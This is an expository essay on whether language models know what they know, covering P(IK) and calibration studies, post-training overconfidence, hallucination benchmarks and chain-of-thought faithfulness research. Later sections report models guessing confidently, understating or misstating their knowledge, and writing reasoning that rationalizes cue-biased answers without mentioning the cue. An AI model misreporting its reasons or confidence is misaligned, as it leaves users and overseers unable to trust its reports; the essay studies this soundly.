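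### P(IK): predicting success before answering

The model estimates P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. The 52-billion-parameter model had to be trained to make this estimate, with labels based on whether its own answers to questions were correct.

Suppose the question was which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a certain date. The researchers had the model answer it 30 times, with each token picked at random according to the model's probabilities, and compared every answer with the accepted one. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, they added the question to the training data 30 times, labeled "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times.

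The prediction comes from an added output, or head, which turns the model's activations at the last token of the question into a single probability $p$. It is separate from the output that gives probabilities for the next token. The researchers trained the head and the rest of the model together, with the same kind of penalty as in ordinary pretraining. For this question, the average penalty is

$$L(p) = -\frac{20\ln p + 10\ln(1-p)}{30}$$

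The penalty is 0.84 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $p = 0.5$. It is lowest, at 0.64, when $p = 2/3$, the share of right answers. Contradictory labels on the same question therefore train the model to give a probability instead of a yes or no.

For most of the scores, however, the researchers labeled each question as either known or not known. A question counted as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, so 20 out of 30 counted the same as 30 out of 30, and 15 out of 30 counted as not known. This makes AUROC easy to compute, but it slightly penalizes accurate predictions. The researchers also used the average squared gap between prediction and label, as Lin and colleagues had. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on this measure. A model that correctly predicted 2/3 for a question with 20 right answers out of 30 would still have a gap of 1/3 and a score of 0.11.

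The label "I know" is also too strong, because P(IK) measures how often the model will answer correctly, which doesn't always require knowledge. In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. Someone choosing numbers at random would be right about three times in four. The sampling method is still used despite this limitation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates P(IK) from 20 answers per question, and uses it to check that a different internal signal doesn't merely reflect how well the model knows the answer.

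#### From trivia to other tasks

The researchers trained one version of the largest model on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
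| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On new trivia questions, the model trained on trivia was very well calibrated and was good at telling the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On LAMBADA and GSM8K, it did only somewhat better than chance. Most of the improvement in the right-hand column comes from training on the tested tasks. GSM8K was not one of the training tasks, so its rise from 0.624 to 0.752 is the best evidence in the table that varied training carries over to an unfamiliar task.

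The model's calibration did not transfer well to new tasks. After training only on trivia, it gave low P(IK) to almost every LAMBADA passage, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. On GSM8K, training on a broader set of tasks turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one.

Although the model had trained only on trivia, it predicted its success at arithmetic (0.928) better than its success at trivia (0.864). But the arithmetic questions ranged from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, so a person could guess which ones a model would get wrong without knowing anything about that particular model.

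P(IK) also depended on other material in the prompt, although the training questions included no supporting material. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, shorter articles raised P(IK) more than longer ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

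They ran a similar test with hints for GSM8K problems. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct worked solution. Worked solutions that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and solutions to a different problem lowered it.

### "I know this" or "this is easy"?

The researchers themselves noted that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer, and none of these results rules that out. An article containing the answer, or a good hint, makes a question easier for every reader, so P(IK) would have risen from 18% to 78% even if it measured only general difficulty.

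The researchers tested two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own success at trivia. The two models got many of the same questions right, so the informative questions were the 650 that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

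| Which model got the question right | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| B but not A | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher probabilities to questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could answer. Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, because if one group of questions were easier, both models should have given that group higher probabilities. But the differences were only 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B, and each model's average probability was below 50% even on the questions that only it got right.

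The pattern could also arise without a model having any special access to itself. If B is bad at opera, its record during training would include many failures on opera questions, and the head would learn to give such questions low probabilities. Anyone with B's record could learn the same thing.

A second experiment dealt with this by swapping the records. The researchers trained each model to predict both its own success and the other's. If a model has information about itself that isn't in the record, it should predict its own success better than the other model can.

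| AUROC | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Models A and B predicted A's success equally well, but B predicted its own success better than A did, by 0.026. Kadavath and colleagues called this result mixed but encouraging, and found much the same when they looked only at questions on which the two models differed.

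B may simply have been the better predictor. If being B adds $g$ to the AUROC whatever the target, and predicting itself adds $s$ for either model, then $s - g = 0.0002$ from the first column and $s + g = 0.0257$ from the second, so $s$ and $g$ are both about 0.013. This is a rough estimate from a single pair of models. A different model with access to the record could reach an AUROC of about 0.85 or 0.86, and self-prediction added perhaps 0.01.

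#### A larger test in 2026

The swap had a weakness that its designers partly recognized. If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, predicting one is much like predicting the other, so a real advantage in predicting oneself could disappear in the average. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, examined this with three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Without retraining the models, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations at the end of a question and predict whether a given model will answer it correctly. Some probes used the activations of the model being predicted, and others used another model's.

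On full sets of questions, the best outside probe generally did as well as the model's own. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so Ashuach and colleagues rescored the same probes on only the questions where two models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own activations then had a consistent advantage, which closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. They had no advantage on maths, and on one set of school maths problems the outside probes mostly did better.

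The difference between the subjects makes sense because whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on chance details of its training, while the difficulty of a sum depends mostly on the sum itself. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, where models are thought to retrieve facts. These results suggest that the small effect found on trivia questions in 2022 was probably real. They don't show that a model can use the information, because researchers, not the model, extracted it with probes.

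### The title and the first readers

The calibration results supported the title well, provided that the model was large, had no post-training, and received its questions in a favourable format. But a calibrated judgement about who was the first US president shows knowledge about presidents. The claim that models know what *they* know rests on P(IK), for which the evidence was weaker. The models could predict their success only after training on thousands of their own marked answers, and they did so through an output that the original models didn't have. Kadavath and colleagues had also tried training a model to state its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, hoping that it would then need only a few examples to handle new tasks. They set that approach aside after early experiments showed no major gains.

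The abstract qualified the title's claim further, reporting that the models "partially generalize across tasks" but struggle with calibration on new ones. Anthropic announced the work of Kadavath and colleagues on Twitter on 13 July with fewer qualifications than either. It stated that language models "can evaluate whether what they say is true" and can predict whether they'll answer correctly. The announcement didn't mention the training or the solved examples, and the word "mostly" appeared only in the paper's title.

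The newsletter dblalock (2022), by the machine-learning researcher Davis Blalock, covered the paper four days later. Blalock recommended "a long sit" with it to anyone who cared about calibration or AI safety. He noted that asking a model whether its output was correct worked quite well on LAMBADA but not so well on programs, and that small models could be badly miscalibrated when the task was in the wrong format.

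An early test by outsiders came from the University of Oxford in February 2023. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, rebuilt P(True) for OPT, a family of open models, and compared it with a method that never asks the model about its answer. They sampled several answers, used a much smaller model to group those with the same meaning, and measured how spread out the probability was over the groups. The measure is entropy, where $p_c$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$:

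$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If a model gives "Paris" 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94, which suggests serious doubt. The entropy over the two meanings is only 0.33. Kadavath and colleagues had tried entropy without grouping answers by meaning and judged it unreliable, because their larger models often wrote several different programs that were all correct. Grouping by meaning dealt with a similar problem in short answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that, on trivia questions, entropy over meanings predicted the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest version they tested, better than P(True) did. They also wrote that trained predictors such as P(IK) seem unreliable on unfamiliar tasks, citing the 2022 paper's own results.

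That comparison shows that much of the information in a model's evaluation of its own answers may also be available by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. It doesn't show that P(True) was worthless, and OPT was a different and smaller model than Anthropic's largest.

Shanahan (2022) had already raised a more basic objection in *Talking About Large Language Models*, arguing that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. Knowing that the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" are likely to be followed by "Burundi" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan was writing about language models in general and not replying to Anthropic, but the argument applies directly to P(True), which is the probability that "(A)" comes next.

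Kadavath and colleagues had already conceded part of the point, writing that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. Still, the AUROC of 0.864 measures how well the model's forecasts match its results, whatever one thinks "know" means. Shanahan accepted that such words can serve as shorthand for precisely defined mechanisms, and P(IK) is precisely defined. He worried that models had become too convincing for readers to keep the definition in mind, especially when researchers talk to policymakers and the media. That worry applies most to the tweet, less to the paper's title, and least to its tables.

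## Confidence after chat training, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the calibration results of 2022 came from base models, but most people first used a language model as an assistant. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five months after Kadavath and colleagues first posted their study. The one post-trained model in that study had looked badly overconfident until the researchers rescaled its probabilities. Nobody yet knew whether this problem was specific to that model or happened generally when a base model was turned into an assistant.

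### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison on a much stronger model. OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the four options on part of MMLU, the exam questions from the 2022 study, and plotted these probabilities against how often the options were correct. A perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. The base model followed it almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

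An average gap of seven percentage points is modest, but the result is interesting because GPT-4's accuracy didn't suffer. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training can't have removed much knowledge. Post-training also made GPT-4 much better at avoiding common falsehoods, as measured by TruthfulQA, even though it made the model's probabilities a worse guide to which answers to trust.

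Calibration could also differ greatly between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, they were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

### Why rewards distort probabilities

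Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the evidence available to a model makes A right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The model answers A with probability $q$. The pretraining penalty is lowest when $q$ is 0.7. But if training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The model's average score rises with $q$, the probability that it answers A, until $q$ reaches 1. If A is right 70% of the time, a calibrated model that answers A 70% of the time earns 0.58 points on average, and one that always answers A earns 0.7. Training therefore pushes $q$ towards 1, although A's chance of being right stays at 70%. The same happens if people prefer A to B. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues give essentially this explanation in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023).

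Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier self. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best compromise is

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{0.4/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the model answers A 78% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.2$, 95% of the time. So a developer can distort the probabilities to any degree by training harder. The probabilities also no longer mean what they did in a base model. A high token probability now shows that the model consistently gives one answer, which it can do even when there is considerable doubt that the answer is right.

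If this explanation is correct, further training on example answers should do little harm to calibration, because it uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model: the base model, a version trained further on example answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is a strong test of the explanation, though it covers only one family of models.

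The damage can also be reversed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on correct answers and on evaluations of answers. Afterwards, its ECE was 0.034 and its AUROC 0.879. Another round of reinforcement learning on the same data also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because the model got more answers right.

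*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. After post-training, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. When asked about obscure subjects, they gave their answers low probabilities, while the post-trained versions gave invented answers probabilities of 95% or more.

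Rewards may not fully explain the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested post-trained models only in the chat format, in which the model plays an assistant, so it was unclear how much of the problem came from the format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the format does matter, because these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user proposes it. Wording also mattered more after post-training in Llama 2, where *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers than in the base version's.

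### Better at saying "I don't know"

Post-training nevertheless made models more likely to express uncertainty in words. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed had no definite answer, such as "Are we alone in the universe?", and 2,337 similar questions that could be answered from Wikipedia. Software compared each response with a list of sentences expressing uncertainty, and counted the response as uncertain if it was similar enough to one of them.

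Their score, F1, combines precision, the share of admissions that were made about unanswerable questions, with recall, the share of unanswerable questions that drew an admission:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 75.47%, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. A model that admits uncertainty on every question would score 47%, with a precision of 31% and a recall of 100%. GPT-4 and the volunteers each saw only 100 questions, so the size of the gap between them is rough. Larger models and post-trained models generally did better. Vicuna-13B, an assistant built on the LLaMA base model, beat the largest LLaMA, which had five times as many parameters.

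This looks like the opposite of the GPT-4 result because Yin and colleagues measured something else. Their test counted a question as answerable if somebody could answer it, whether or not the model could. GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions it was given, and honestly saying "I don't know" to the others would have lowered its score. The test therefore measures whether a model recognizes a kind of question, as Sabeti's nonsense questions had for GPT-3. A model could learn to hedge on philosophical puzzles without learning anything about which questions it can't answer.

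### Confidence stated in words

Tian and colleagues tested whether chat models could report their confidence directly, with no special training. They asked five models about trivia, school science and popular misconceptions, and had each model give an answer and a probability that the answer was right. In another version, the model gave four candidate answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the answer with the highest probability.

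They compared these numbers with a measure that doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. Most of the companies didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. The results below are ECE figures (lower is better).

| Model and source of confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
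| ChatGPT, agreement of ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated for one answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated for four candidates | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement of ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated for one answer | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated for four candidates | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, agreement of ten answers | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
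| Claude 1, stated for one answer | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1, stated for four candidates | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement, sometimes by a wide margin, and having to consider alternatives helped, as it does with people. But while ChatGPT became less overconfident, its stated confidence wasn't much better for identifying which answers were wrong. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On the science questions, ChatGPT scored 0.752 on this measure with agreement and 0.763 with four candidates, though its ECE had fallen by three quarters. On misconceptions, even the best figures in the table mean that answers given with 80% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time.

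Miao Xiong and colleagues were less encouraged. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), they tested five models, including GPT-4, on harder material such as arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and professional law. The models tended to be overconfident and mostly gave numbers between 80% and 100%, which the researchers thought might come from imitating how people talk. Methods that read a model's probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.522 in one comparison, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models again did better.

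The two groups disagree less than their results suggest. Tian's questions mostly tested whether a model had learned a fact, and familiarity is a useful sign of that. There is no similar sign that a model has made a mistake in one step of a calculation.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone was not enough to get reliable confidence estimates from a model. They trained open models on the models' own answers, each marked right or wrong, and found that a thousand marked answers were enough to beat the other methods they tested. The training worked well only when it adjusted the model's internal processing. The training behind P(IK), the 2022 study's prediction of whether a model would answer correctly, also did this, but the newer method needed far fewer resources and carried over better to new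 questions.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that many of the trained models could estimate how likely *other* models were to be right. This is useful for anyone who wants reliable warnings of likely errors, but it weakens the case for calling the result self-knowledge, as a similar finding did for P(True) in 2022.

### Asking a model to check its work

A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones should be able to improve its answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues, tested this by having a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again based on its review, all without outside help. Earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had often used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a user who doesn't have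 those answers could not do.

GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89% after a second review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review.

GPT-4's drop in score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model couldn't recognize its own errors. It started with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so if it had corrected all nine but changed ten right answers to wrong ones, its score would still have dropped. The instruction to find problems also implies that there are some, and a model trained to please people may claim to find them. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper on self-correction, cites evidence that models become more confident in an earlier answer when they see it again, but give too much weight to contrary advice,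 which a request to find problems rather resembles. Still, a model with a good internal check would have kept most of its 191 right answers.

### What the activations contain

A model's activations may contain information that its words leave out. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave open models true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded the activations at one layer. They trained a probe to predict from those activations whether a statement was true. The probe was right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model, when tested on a subject left out of its training.

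The labels in that experiment came from people, so the probe might have learned something the model itself never uses. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to do without labels, one that, as *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes it, finds answers to yes-no questions from unlabelled activations alone. The researchers write each question out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being true, and training minimises

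$$(p_1 - (1 - p_2))^2 + \min(p_1, p_2)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. The formula does not use the right answer. The hope is that, among the features in the activations that meet both conditions, truth is the most prominent.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann thought that hope was misplaced. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they trained both kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, and the probes failed to generalise. A probe could fail this way if it detected only whether two names often appear together. It would correctly mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Paris is the capital of Japan" as false, but get both wrong once a "not" was added. The formula doesn't rule out such substitutes for truth, because many other properties also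 flip when a "yes" becomes a "no".

Levinstein and Herrmann considered it an open empirical question whether models have an internal record of truth, and thought these probes hadn't answered it. Their objection matters less for a modest claim about confidence. If a probe reliably predicts which answers are wrong on the kind of question people ask, it is useful whatever it detects, even though its success doesn't show that the model holds a belief about its answer.

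To learn whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and observe the effect. Javier Ferrando and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler patterns. Some patterns were active for names of athletes, films, cities and songs about which the model could recall facts, and others for names about which it couldn't. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the chat model decline questions about familiar names, while strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

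The researchers had found the patterns with a tool trained on the base model, yet the same patterns controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently connected "I don't know" to a signal that already existed. The circuit that Anthropic described in Claude in 2025, in which a familiar name switches off a default refusal, is consistent with this. Because the signal tracks names rather than facts, an assistant can decline questions about obscure people and still be badly overconfident on other questions.

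*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* makes the general point that a model can contain information about its errors, and sometimes act on it, without that information being available when it assesses itself. The paper cites, among other evidence, a 2026 experiment in which internal representations of confidence drove models' decisions to abstain, and another in which models' stated confidence did not guide whether they abstained, even when penalties for errors made abstaining the best choice. If both results hold up, the confidence a chat model reports to its user comes at least partly from something other than the signal that governs its behaviour.

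### Scoring rules that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued that benchmarks discourage developers from training models to act on any usable confidence signal they contain. They said most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model gets the best score by never saying it.

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. If a test gives one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the model scores 60 by declining the other 40 questions and an expected 70 by guessing. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the 30 expected wrong guesses reduce the expected score to 40, while declining still scores 60.

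Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and take off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, with 75% it costs three, and with 90% it costs nine. A model then needs to know roughly how likely it is to be right in order to do well.

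This argument explains guessing well, provided that developers train for what benchmarks reward. They don't train on the leaderboards themselves, at least not openly, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that training generally improves what developers measure, and they seldom measure calibration. The argument only partly explains poor calibration, because exams that ignore confidence reward neither misstating it nor stating it accurately. A student who has to guess can still write "about 25% sure" next to the guess without losing a mark.

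### Who guesses in 2026

One current test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, does penalise wrong answers. It asks difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores a refusal, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In late 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, although Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

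The test also measures what the company calls a "hallucination rate," which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on the questions it did not get right. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, the company reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

The most accurate models are not the ones that guess least. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, roughly two thirds of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got only about 59% right, but about 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points on an exam that counted only right answers, but its net score is eight points lower, as one would expect from Kalai's argument if a model guesses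 too freely.

A low rate does not prove self-knowledge, though, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. In an earlier 2026 edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The ideal rate is also not zero, since even a perfectly calibrated model will often be wrong if it answers whenever it is 60% sure.

The hallucination rate also depends heavily on who defines it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the model's performance. Neither number is comparable with Artificial Analysis' rates.

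### Knowing more than it claims

Models sometimes underestimate what they know. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on facts about the American economy at specific dates, such as the inflation rate for June 2023 or a company's share price at the end of a given month. They wanted to find out whether investors could trust a model's statement that it doesn't already know the outcome it is "predicting". Each question had one version in which the model picked a value from a short list, and another in which it picked a value paired with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value".

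GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that the researchers used to measure knowledge, compared with about 27% expected by chance. It claimed to know only 38% of the full set, which also includes facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Its claims were somewhat informative, since it was right about 95% of the facts it said it knew and 61% of those it said it didn't. Two small Qwen models instead claimed to know more than they did. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts and was right about 36%.

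Some of GPT-5's underclaiming is reasonable. The largest gap between its accuracy and its claims to know was on share prices, where it picked the right figure 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time. Someone who recognises $55.51 among four prices might honestly deny knowing the price, because recognising a number is easier than recalling it. The effect of a pretended date is harder to justify. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed GPT-5's claims about its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. Cammarata had made much the same point about GPT-3's nonsense answers in 2020.

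Models also have trouble identifying themselves. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that they could generally identify their own family but might not identify their exact version, and that when asked which model had written a text, they mostly named GPT or Claude models. A quick experiment in Variengien's *LLMs don’t know who they are* (5 December 2026) had a similar result with the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Without the introductory text that normally states their identity, they could identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version.

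Variengien also asked models to estimate their own score on an index of general ability. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, gave itself about the same score as the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting the models search the web and test themselves by writing code barely changed their estimates. Estimates changed mostly when a model worked out the date its knowledge of events ended and inferred that it must have been released later.

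An outsider could make the same inference from the same date. Variengien suspects that models' beliefs about themselves come mainly from text about earlier models rather than from the millions of hard tasks they worked through in training. That would explain why their errors tend to be underestimates. Text written before a model's release can describe only its predecessors, so a model that relies on it will tend to underrate itself as long as each generation improves on the last.

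## Models that misreport their own reasons, 2023 to 2025

A model that judges its own ability from text about earlier models is relying on general knowledge about AI, not on anything particular to itself. Psychologists had found that people do something similar when they explain their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

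In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

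Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they may not consult any memory of how they made it, but instead infer a plausible cause and report that. The best evidence came from students who read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, either with or without a passage about a messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted almost the same effect. The readers' reports about themselves therefore contained nothing that an outsider couldn't have supplied. On this view, even a correct report is an inference that happens to be right.

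Other psychologists disagreed. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion with that of Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports should again serve as "a rich source of data". Nisbett and Wilson had also looked for situations where people would be wrong, though they admitted that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

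Critics of language models borrowed a method from the stocking study. They change something that shouldn't matter, measure how far the answers shift, and check whether the explanations mention the change. The method works even better on a model than on a person, because a researcher can ask the same question thousands of times, with and without the change, and the model doesn't remember earlier attempts.

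### Explanations that fit only one answer

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4, tested its explanations differently in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They asked whether an explanation fit the answer it came with, and whether it also let a reader predict what the model would do with other inputs. GPT-4's explanations usually fit the answer, even when the answer was wrong, but they were often inconsistent with what the model did in similar cases.

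*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, for example, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions and explain their answers, asked people to infer from each explanation how the model would answer related questions, and then put those questions to the model. On questions with two possible answers, people's inferences were right about 80% of the time for both models. Guessing would get 50%, so the explanations gave people some useful information, but the researchers considered 80% low.

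That figure doesn't show how much the explanation itself helped. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having other models predict the answers of Qwen 3 models with and without an explanation. Explanations consistently improved the predictions, even when the predicting model could already see the original question and answer. Explanations written for the user helped more than the reasoning the models had produced before answering. This is decent evidence that explanations carry information about how a model behaves, though an explanation can improve predictions and still leave out something that affected the answer.

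### When the answer is always A

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the method of the stocking experiment to chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Many people had hoped that this reasoning would show how the model reached its answer.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. In one version of the prompt, they arranged the options in the solved examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, they suggested an answer and then asked what the model thought. The model wrote out its reasoning and answered, and the researchers compared its answers with those it gave without the pattern or the suggestion. They then read the reasoning for any mention of either.

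*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that biasing models towards wrong answers significantly reduced their accuracy, and that the models often wrote chains of thought that rationalized the wrong answer. As with the stockings, an option's position influenced the choice, but the explanation argued for the option on its merits and didn't mention the bias.

Later researchers tried other cues. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a prompt in which a black square stands next to the right answer in every example and next to a wrong answer in the final question. Its remedy is to train the model to resist such cues. Removing the hidden influence makes the reasoning more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the model better at reporting any influence that remains.

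### Does the written reasoning do any work?

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning at all, whereas Turpin's experiments had tested whether something outside the reasoning shaped it. The researchers collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, using an assistant model with 175 billion parameters.

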